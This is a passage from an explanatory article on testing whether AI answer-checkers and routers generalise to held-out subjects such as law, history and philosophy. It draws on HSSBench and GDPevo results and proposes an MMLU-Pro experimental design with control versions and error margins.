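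People with a legal problem rarely have a list of ten possible answers that includes the correct one. LEXam, the law exam benchmark that Lee and colleagues used to test their checkers, includes both open-ended and multiple-choice questions. An open-ended law question may require a student to work out which legal issues a set of facts raises, choose the relevant rules and argue for a conclusion. The options in a multiple-choice question usually make this easier by suggesting what the issue is.

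Open-ended answers also make correctness harder to define. Two lawyers can reach different conclusions and both deserve good marks, while a third can reach the expected conclusion through a bad argument. In such cases, a confidence estimator trained on right-or-wrong marks has no obvious target, and a checker has to judge the argument instead of finding the one correct option.

*HSSBench* (Kang, Gong et al., 2025) tests models on humanities and social science questions, each with an image. The full set has 13,152 multiple-choice questions. The researchers made some of them open-ended, but only where they still made sense without the options. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, when it wrote out its reasoning.

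| Subject | Multiple choice | Guessing | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 35.0 | 24.6 | 9.3 |
| Economics | 28.6 | 21.9 | 16.4 |
| Culture | 34.6 | 25.0 | 1.9 |

Guessing accounts for most of the overall fall from 35.0 percent on multiple-choice questions to 9.3 percent on open-ended ones. If the model either knows an answer or guesses at random, a multiple-choice score of 35.0 percent means that it knows about 14 percent of the answers. The equivalent figure is 9 percent for economics, where the open-ended score is higher, and 13 percent for culture, where the open-ended score is far lower. The comparison isn't exact because the open-ended questions are a selected subset, but it suggests that multiple-choice scores can mislead about which subjects a model knows best.

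Selection also removes the questions least suited to multiple choice. Some of Kang and colleagues' original questions had several correct answers, which they combined into a single option. Open-ended versions of multiple-choice questions still leave out tasks that nobody could turn into multiple choice, such as drafting a contract or interpreting an ambiguous source.

A good score on held-out law questions doesn't rule out failure in real use, which brings other changes that a category test doesn't cover. A lawyer may ask about a 200-page case file, a law passed last month or a dispute in another country. A user may leave out an important fact and supply it three messages later. A router may have to choose among language models that did not exist when it was trained.

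### What such a test can refute

Category tests are still worth running because they take few resources and hold more features constant than a test on real users' requests could. They are most useful for disproving broad claims. A clear failure in law refutes the claim that a checker works in every subject, but success in law leaves every other subject untested. For example, step-by-step checkers have an advantage in mathematics, but it did not hold up when Lee and colleagues tested them across MMLU-Pro's 14 categories.

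Failure on a held-out category is evidence against generalisation only if success was possible. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents improve with experience of business tasks, explains why the choice of training and test tasks matters. An agent may succeed by copying a procedure if the training tasks show exactly how to do the test tasks. If the two sets have nothing useful in common, a lack of improvement is not evidence about the agent's ability to learn. *GDPevo* therefore specifies in advance what knowledge should carry over and what will differ in the test.

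A checker trained on the subject being tested provides part of this evidence. VersaPRM's large gain in law shows that a large gain was possible there, so the small gains of mathematics-trained checkers count as a real failure of transfer. In history, VersaPRM gained little, so the small gains of mathematics-trained checkers are much weaker evidence of such a failure.

### A minimum design

A researcher could meet most of these requirements with MMLU-Pro by training on the six categories usually counted as STEM and keeping law, history and philosophy for the final test. They would use psychology only to choose settings. They would leave health, business, economics and "Other" out of the main comparison because researchers disagree about how to classify them.

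The experiment needs three trained versions, with the same number of questions and training steps:

| Version | Training questions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Format control | 4,000 on everyday common sense, in the same multiple-choice format | Shows the effect of format practice |
| STEM only | 4,000 from the STEM categories | Shows the effect of STEM training |
| In-domain reference | About 3,010 STEM and 990 law, history and philosophy | Shows what training on the missing subjects adds |

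The reference must not train on its own test questions. The researcher can divide the 1,981 law, history and philosophy questions into two halves, keeping near-duplicates in the same half, and train one reference on each. Each reference answers the half it hasn't seen, so every question counts in the final score. The STEM categories have 1,878 questions left over for measuring in-domain accuracy.

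Training each of the four versions three times, including both references, takes 12 runs. This requires little compute for a probe or a router but a lot for a large language model. For a language model, the researcher should also report the base model's score before any of this training. The researcher should compare a checker with majority voting, and a router with the single best language model.

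After choosing the settings on psychology, the researcher freezes them and scores the final test once. The results should include each category's score, the paired differences between versions and the number of questions that only one version gets right. If those questions make up 10 percent of the test, the margin of error on a difference is about 1.4 percentage points for all three categories together, 1.9 for law, 2.8 for philosophy and 3.2 for history. Variation between training runs will widen these margins.

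Two further tests need no extra training. The first would use SuperGPQA's law and history questions, with its physics questions as a comparison, to check whether the results hold for questions from another source. For the second, about 200 of the original test questions would be rewritten as open-ended ones and experts would mark the answers. This would reveal any large fall in performance without answer options, but not a small one, because the margin of error for a sample of that size is up to 7 points.

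The researcher should also decide before training how large a loss would count as a failure. If the limit is 3 points and the margin of error is 1.4, a loss of 1 point compared with the reference would support the claim that the system transfers to these three subjects. A loss of 5 points would refute the claim, and a loss of 3 points would leave it undecided.
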